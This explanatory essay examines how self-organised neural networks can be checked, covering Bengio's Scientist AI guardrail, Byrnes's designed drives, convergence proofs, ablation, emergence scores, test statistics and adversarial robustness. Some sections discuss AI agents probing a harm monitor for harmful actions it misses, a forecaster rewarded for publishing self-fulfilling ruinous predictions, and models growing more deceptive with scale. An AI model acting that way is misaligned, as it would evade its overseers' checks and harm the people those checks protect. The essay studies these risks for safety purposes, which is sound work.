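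Designers can write down what a network is for without training it on that description. This may be safer, since a network that has never received a score for meeting the description has had no chance to learn to exploit that score. But if designers train many networks and keep only those that pass a test based on the description, they are optimising for the test, even though they never train a network on it. Suppose a network with the wrong goal has a 1% chance of passing by luck. One such network will probably fail, but if the designers train 1,000 of them, about ten will pass and be kept.

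A written objective makes a system easier to check, because it specifies what the system was supposed to do. But it can also make the system less likely to serve people's ends, because strong optimisation exploits whatever the objective leaves out.

### A predictor without goals of its own

Bengio and colleagues propose to keep a written objective but remove any incentive for the system to change the world. Their Scientist AI would combine a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It is meant to explain why a person wrote something, whereas a language model learns to produce what a person would write. It could then account for a lie in its data without needing to repeat it.

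Rewarding a system for accurate prediction can itself give it an incentive to influence events. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of surviving the year if nobody publishes a forecast. If a trusted system announces that the bank will almost certainly fail, customers withdraw their money, and the bank then has a 99% chance of failing. The average surprise is 0.47 bits for the honest forecast of 90% survival but only 0.08 bits for the forecast of failure, so a system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would score better by publishing the forecast that ruins the bank.

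Bengio and colleagues propose that the system forecast events in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. The right answer is then 90%, whatever effect the announcement would have. They would also fix the training objective in advance and keep it independent of interactions with the real world. The objective has a single best solution, and they argue that more computing power would bring the system closer to that solution, making the system safer and more accurate. Current systems, by contrast, tend to become more prone to deception as companies train them with more computing power.

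One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause various harms, and the action goes ahead only if the risk is below a limit set by people. Unlike the gatekeepers on the motorway, the Scientist AI would have to judge almost any action.

The main objection is that the proxy problem returns. Someone has to define the harms, and an agent that searches for actions the guardrail accepts will tend to find harmful ones that the definitions miss. The proposal partly answers this by letting people ask the system to explain its estimate in detail and refuse an action when it is uncertain. A second objection is that goals might form inside the predictor anyway, as preferences formed in PaN. Bengio and colleagues describe several safeguards against this, but their paper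 is a research plan that they argue for without equations. Its guarantee applies to the best solution to the objective, which a real system with limited computing power would only approximate.

If the plan works, restricting what the objective is about would make the system easier for people to check and bring it closer to their intentions. The objective would still be more explicit than in most present systems.

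### A brain-like learner with designed drives

Byrnes thinks a learner modelled on the brain would need goals, and that someone would have to design their source. *Two subsystems*, a chapter he revised in 2026 for his introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, starts with random outputs and learns during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* likewise describes the Steering Subsystem as mostly hardwired and as the source of the Learning Subsystem's goals.

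On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status largely because their steering systems reward different things, even though their cortices use similar learning algorithms. Self-organisation explains how the cortex acquires knowledge, but not what the animal uses it for.

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering system into three groups. The first contains drives that are necessary for intelligence, probably including curiosity. The second contains human drives that intelligence doesn't require, most importantly the social instincts behind sympathy and guilt. He notes that some sociopaths are highly competent without the usual social instincts. The third contains anything else a programmer might choose, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He expects developers to include the first and third groups by default and leave out the second.

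He thinks leaving the steering system almost empty wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI with nothing but curiosity might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people entirely. Good training data wouldn't be enough either, since some sociopaths grow up in loving families. The neuroscience entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins has a similar picture of two subsystems but doesn't regard catastrophic accidents as a risk, so the anatomy alone doesn't settle whether they are one.

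PaN supports Byrnes's view that something outside the learning rule has to determine what counts as good for the system. Although PaN seeks reward without a steering system, Li chose its sensors and decided which actions would stimulate them. Since PaN favours strong input, that wiring does much of what Byrnes attributes to the hypothalamus and brainstem.

A more serious objection is that designed drives are also proxies, and a drive to increase a bank balance is an especially bad one. Byrnes accepts this and lists another option, a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but notes that nobody knows how to build it.

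Giving a self-organised network a chosen goal is difficult partly because no one knows in advance which parts of it will represent a given concept. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which may be a bird. Its genes can't connect the escape reaction to the neurons in its visual cortex that recognise birds, because the cortex learns from scratch and nothing determines in advance which neurons those will be. Instead, a second, innate visual system in the brainstem detects the dark shape directly. A programmer who wanted to reward honesty would face the same problem. The network might learn what honesty is, but the programmer couldn't know beforehand where in the network that knowledge would be, and no known visual or verbal cue for honesty is as simple as a dark shape overhead.

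## How a self-organised network can be checked

Nobody can choose in advance where a self-organised network will represent honesty, but people can examine the network once it has formed. Mathematical analysis of its learning rule works best for showing that the network will settle into a stable state, and inspecting its parts works best for showing what it has learned. Behavioural tests are the main way to check whether it serves the ends people intend, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

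### Proving that a network settles

Researchers usually prove that a network will settle by finding a function that falls whenever the network changes and can't fall below some minimum. Unlike some of Leen's networks, a network with such a function can't repeat the same loop of changes forever.

Take a single weight w that changes at the rate w − w³. This is the downhill slope of

E = ¼(w² − 1)²

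so E falls until w stops moving. It can stop at −1, 0 or 1, but the slightest disturbance pushes it away from 0, which leaves two stable states. Suppose w connects a smoke detector to an alarm. At 1, smoke sets off the alarm, and at −1, smoke keeps it quiet. A weight that starts at 0.1 goes to 1, and one that starts at −0.1 goes to −1. E is zero in both states, and the proof holds equally well for both. If the starting weights are random and centred on zero, half of the alarms will be useless.

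A more detailed proof can help by showing that a weight above 0 never becomes negative, so an engineer who starts every weight at 0.5 can guarantee a working alarm. But the engineer has to know which state is wanted, and E doesn't contain that information.

The guarantee also requires small steps. With updates of 3(w − w³), a weight that starts at 0.5 jumps to 1.6, where E is almost five times higher, and then to −6.4. In most learning rules the function is an average over the training data, so new data can shift or remove the stable states.

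Settling is even less informative in a predictive coding network, where each layer predicts the activity of the next. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) defines the network's energy as half the sum of the squared prediction errors. When the network only has to respond to an input, its lowest energy is zero whatever the weights are, so an untrained network settles to zero energy just as a trained one does. For example, with an input of 1 and a single weight, the next layer settles at 0.3 if the weight is 0.3 and at 5 if the weight is 5, and the energy is zero both times.

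Equilibrium propagation, the method used to train this network, has a more useful proof. The network first settles on its own. The designer then adds to the energy a small multiple of a loss function, which measures the distance from the correct answer, and the network settles again, slightly closer to that answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the two states, using only local signals. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* recounts a proof by Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio that these changes follow the gradient of the loss function as the multiple approaches zero. The network is therefore learning an objective that the designer wrote, and the learning rule deserves about as much trust as that objective does.

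An older variant fixes the outputs partway towards the correct answer instead of adding a cost. Kerjan and colleagues point out that its updates don't in general follow the gradient of any objective. The two procedures look similar, but we can state what the network is minimising only for the one that adds a cost.

### Looking inside

Inspecting a network requires access to its activities and weights, and usually a set of inputs whose contents people already know. To find out what a unit encodes, a researcher shows the network many inputs and records which ones make the unit active. This establishes a correlation between the unit's activity and the contents of the inputs, but the rest of the network may not use the unit, or may use it for something else.

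Removing the unit and measuring what changes, called ablation, is a stronger test, but it can miss a unit's role when another unit does the same job. If two units both detect smoke and the alarm sounds when either is active, silencing one changes nothing, so someone who removes units one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair would reveal the mistake, but a layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs. Removing terms from a neuron's goal one at a time, as Schneider's group did, can mislead in the same way.

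Inspection can also find a real fault that is not the important one. In the forward-forward method, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, each layer learns to be strongly active for real examples and weakly active for false ones, such as an image with the wrong label. A layer's score, called its "goodness", is usually the sum of its squared activities. Some versions add up goodness across layers, so a later layer can score well because earlier layers have already separated real examples from false ones. A common loss is log(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin between the goodness of real and false examples. The size of its gradient with respect to m is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so a later layer that inherits a margin of 3 gets little training signal.

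*Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) detected this free-riding and repaired it, but the repair did not close the accuracy gap with backpropagation. Without the repair and the second measurement, free-riding would have looked like a good explanation for the gap.

### Measuring a collective property

People often say that a self-organised network is more than the sum of its parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that this should mean something testable: the parts must carry synergistic information, which is available only from several of them together. The most practical of their three tests uses the score

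Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part now; V later)

where V is some property of the whole system and the sum runs over all the parts. A positive score means that V predicts its own future better than the separate parts can, even when their contributions are added up.

Suppose three units each hold a random bit. The bits keep changing, but their parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, stays the same. The current parity therefore predicts the next parity perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. No single unit gives any information about the parity, so Ψ is 1 − 0 = 1.

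Now give all three units a copy of another bit that never changes, and let V include both this bit and the parity. V carries 2 bits about its own future. Each unit carries 1 bit about V's future, from the copy, so Ψ is 2 − 3 = −1. The parity is still as collective as before, but the formula subtracts the same copied bit three times. A positive score is therefore good evidence of a collective property, but a negative score doesn't show whether there is one.

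The result also depends on what the researcher counts as a part, which property and time interval they choose, and, for the other two tests, which definition of redundancy they use. Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory doesn't settle any of these choices, and recommend repeating the analysis with different ones.

A collective property is not necessarily useful. In an experiment by Riedl, groups of ten language-model agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. The tests found emergence, but neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups succeeded, and groups did better when they had both.

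Combining the measurement with ablation, which means removing parts of the network, gives stronger evidence. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues studied attention heads, the components of a language model that combine information from different words. They ranked the heads in several models by how synergistic they were. Removing the most synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. This shows that the synergistic heads matter to those tasks, but not whether the tasks are what people want the model to do.

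### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Behavioural tests need no access to the inside of a network, only a set of cases and a way to recognise failure. Suppose a network passes 3,000 independent tests without failing once. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. A higher failure rate makes a clean run even less likely, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean tests. A single failure in the 3,000 raises it to 0.16%.

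At a failure rate of 0.1%, a system that makes a million decisions a day fails 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. If 3,000 images come from 30 videos, and a network that fails on one image of a video tends to fail on the rest, the testers effectively have 30 trials, and the limit on the failure rate is about 10%. The test cases also have to come from the same distribution as the real ones. If the tests leave out a kind of case that makes up 1% of real cases, the network could fail all of them, which raises the limit to about 1.1%. If the network has learned a goal that differs from the intended one, the difference may appear only in cases like these.

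Choosing a candidate by its test result also weakens that result as evidence, since some candidates pass by luck. Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, reports each network's best accuracy on the test images at any point in training, and warns that this makes the figures optimistic.

### Networks that keep learning

This arithmetic applies only to a fixed network. If the network keeps learning, as D𝜋's does, the 3,000 test results soon describe an earlier version of it. Its behaviour may have hardly changed, but the old tests can't show that.

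The simplest remedy is to freeze everything in the network that adapts, including the weights, thresholds like SAILnet's and any running averages. The limit then holds as long as the inputs come from the same distribution. But freezing removes the ability to adapt, which is often the reason for choosing a self-organising network, and a frozen network can still start to fail when conditions change.

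A designer can instead let the network keep learning but cap how far its weights can move in total from their tested values. A cap on each update would not be enough, because 1,000 updates of 0.001 in the same direction add up to 1. Suppose a single neuron adds up its weighted inputs. If its input vector has a length of at most 10 and its weight vector moves by at most 0.05, its output changes by at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Testers can therefore choose to pass an answer only if it is correct by a margin of more than 0.5. After 3,000 such passes, the 0.1% limit covers every version of the neuron within the cap.

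Deep networks make this much harder because each layer can amplify changes in the layers before it. If ten layers each double a change, it grows about 1,000 times. A cap tight enough to guarantee anything may then prevent useful learning.

Repeated testing works for any network, but each round covers only the version tested and needs fresh cases. The risk of accepting a bad version also builds up over the rounds. Keeping the total risk over 20 rounds at 5% limits each round to 0.25%, which requires about 6,000 tests without a failure per round instead of 3,000.

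The most sensible arrangement is probably to let a copy of the network learn while the tested version stays frozen and in use, and to switch only when the copy passes its tests. This keeps untested versions from making real decisions, although the frozen version may be out of date by the time its replacement is ready. Retesting a copy that failed counts as another round.

### Accuracy at scale

Accuracy also matters, because a network that fails too often is hard to trust however it learned. For a long time, local learning rules worked only on small problems. Recent results are much better, but mostly for rules that give every part of the network some information about the task.

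*Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared learning methods on ImageNet. SoftHebb, a purely local Hebbian rule in which neurons compete to respond, reached 26.1% accuracy, against 58.8% for backpropagation in the same architecture. The paper's own method keeps the Hebbian rule for the size of each weight change but takes the direction from the sign of the gradient that backpropagation calculates from the task error. This raised accuracy to 53.7%, and in a larger network, ResNet-50, the method came within 3 points of backpropagation.

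The local part does contribute. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network scored 86.7% with both parts and 63.2% with the sign alone, although the sign-only version was trained crudely, with steps of a fixed size. But the method needs a complete backward pass to get the signs, so it loses the locality that made Hebbian learning attractive.

Forward-forward learning trains each layer without passing error signals back from later layers. Chen built a strong version and compared it with backpropagation in the same eight-layer design. The forward-forward version was 2.4 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 behind on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of 10. On artificial data, however, it overtook backpropagation as the number of categories grew. Anyone who had tested only on artificial data would have expected it to do well on larger problems.

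Chen cites an earlier forward-forward result of 51.6% accuracy on the full ImageNet, from a widened 18-layer network. The ordinary version of the network reached 69.6% with backpropagation in Hua and colleagues' tests.

In the largest experiment, reported in *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens, or pieces of text. They split the 24 layers into two or four modules and passed no error signals between them. Each module learns by predicting the next token itself. It turns its activity into a prediction using a read-only copy of the final module's output weights, so activity maps to predictions in the same way in every module.

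| Learning rule | Test | Local rule | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian alone | ImageNet | 26.1% | 58.8% |
| Hebbian with the gradient's sign | ImageNet | 73.1% | 76.0% |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | ImageNet | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| Forward-forward | CIFAR-100 | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| Two separate modules | Six language tests | 45.8% | 46.1% |

Each row compares networks of the same or nearly the same design, but the designs differ between rows, so the rows shouldn't be compared with one another.

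The result in the bottom row is impressive, but the network is far from self-organised. Backpropagation still trains the 12 layers inside each module, and every module has the task as its objective. Performance also got worse as learning became more local. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 3.1% higher with two modules than with backpropagation through the whole network, and 6.1% higher with four. The researchers didn't try eight, because the extra prediction heads would have added 89% to the computation in their smallest model.

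The predictive coding network also learns from the task, since equilibrium propagation minimises a loss based on the correct labels. The purely Hebbian rule is the only one in the table that forms its features without using the task, and it performs by far the worst.

### Are these networks easier to read?

Few researchers have directly measured how easily a self-organised network can be checked. Yin and colleagues come closest, because each of their modules makes a prediction that people can read. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the earlier modules' predictions matched the final one 71–75% of the time, compared with 16–51% when the researchers read the middle layers of an ordinary model through its own output weights. The readable predictions make it easier to follow how a prediction develops from module to module, but the computation inside each module is as obscure as in any other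 network.

A network that learns by a simple rule can still be hard to understand. In *RECAP*, Zhang (2026) feeds images of digits into a fixed network of 1,024 randomly connected units and rounds each unit's average activity to one of eight levels. For each digit, a Hebbian-like rule strengthens the link between two units when they are at the same level and weakens it when they aren't. The method then labels a new image as the digit whose stored links it matches best. Anyone can follow this procedure and list the links behind an answer, but the list explains very little because each digit has about 157,000 links between units that were connected at random. Infomorphic neurons have goals that are easy to understand, which is a different advantage from having learned contents that are easy to understand.

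### Noise and deliberate attacks

Zhang designed this network to cope with damaged images, and the results show how a claim of robustness can depend on the measure. Training used only clean digits, and the tests added 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog. The last column gives the rise in each network's error as a share of the rise for AlexNet, an older image network.

| Network | Error on clean digits | Relative rise in error |
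|---|---|---|
| Zhang's Hebbian network | 11.7% | 34.1% |
| Standard linear readout of the same random units | 6.3% | 55.0% |
| Small network trained by backpropagation | 1.9% | 52.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.9% | 99.9% |

Zhang's network degrades least, but it makes many more errors before any damage. Going by these averages, if damage raised AlexNet's error by 30 points, Zhang's network would be wrong 22% of the time and the small backpropagation network 18%. Zhang's network makes fewer mistakes than the small backpropagation network only when AlexNet's error rises by more than about 54 points. It makes fewer than ResNet-18 when the rise is more than about 16 points.

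It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the Hebbian rule. Rounding the activities to eight levels removes small disturbances by itself, and the standard readout didn't use rounding. Giving both readouts the same rounded activities would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of rounding.

Noise can affect weights as well as inputs. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports that random changes to trained weights did less harm after training with predictive coding than after training with backpropagation, but only in a toy network.

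Deliberate attacks are a harder test. They use adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. The standard method calculates how the network's error depends on each pixel, then changes every pixel slightly to increase the error. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) describes biologically inspired rules as intrinsically robust to such attacks. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) reports that small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 resisted attacks better with a mainly Hebbian rule than with backpropagation.

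Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, found a serious problem with this kind of evidence. They studied learning rules that replace some of the weights in the error calculation with fixed random numbers. Networks trained this way looked more robust than ones trained by backpropagation. But the attacks had used the same random numbers to decide how to alter each pixel, so they often pushed pixels in the wrong direction.

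Suppose a network's output is 2x₁ − 3x₂, and an attacker wants to lower it by changing each input by 0.1. The right attack lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which reduces the output by 0.5. If the attacker's calculation uses random numbers in place of 2 and −3, and both happen to be positive, the attacker lowers both inputs and the output rises by 0.1. The network then looks robust because the attack was calculated from the wrong weights.

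Lin and Sengupta copied the trained weights into a second network that calculates errors in the ordinary way, designed attacks using that network, and used them on the original. These attacks were much more effective, and the researchers concluded that the earlier robustness was "largely an artifact of gradient obfuscation". They did not test Hebbian learning, predictive coding, forward-forward or equilibrium propagation, so their result doesn't refute claims that these methods are robust, but it does mean that such claims need to be tested with attacks based on the network's real weights. *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners* (2025), for instance, attributes robustness to a rule's independence from precise gradients, but the network would also appear robust if the attacks were badly aimed.

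The best evidence for real robustness comes from Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024). In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, they tested these models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found them about as robust as networks trained specifically to resist attacks, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. This held for natural damage to the images and for attacks that use only the network's outputs. Because those attacks don't use gradients, a misleading gradient can't explain the result.

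Mansingh and colleagues hypothesise that the protection comes from feedback connections, which let the network settle towards a stable state while it processes an image. If so, the way the network runs matters more than the way it learned. The predictive coding network that Kerjan and colleagues trained on ImageNet doesn't settle like this when in use. It processes each image in a single forward pass, as an ordinary network does, so its accuracy at that scale is no reason to expect the same robustness. Some networks trained by local rules do seem to be robust for reasons specific to those networks, but the general claim that self-organisation makes networks robust doesn't hold up.
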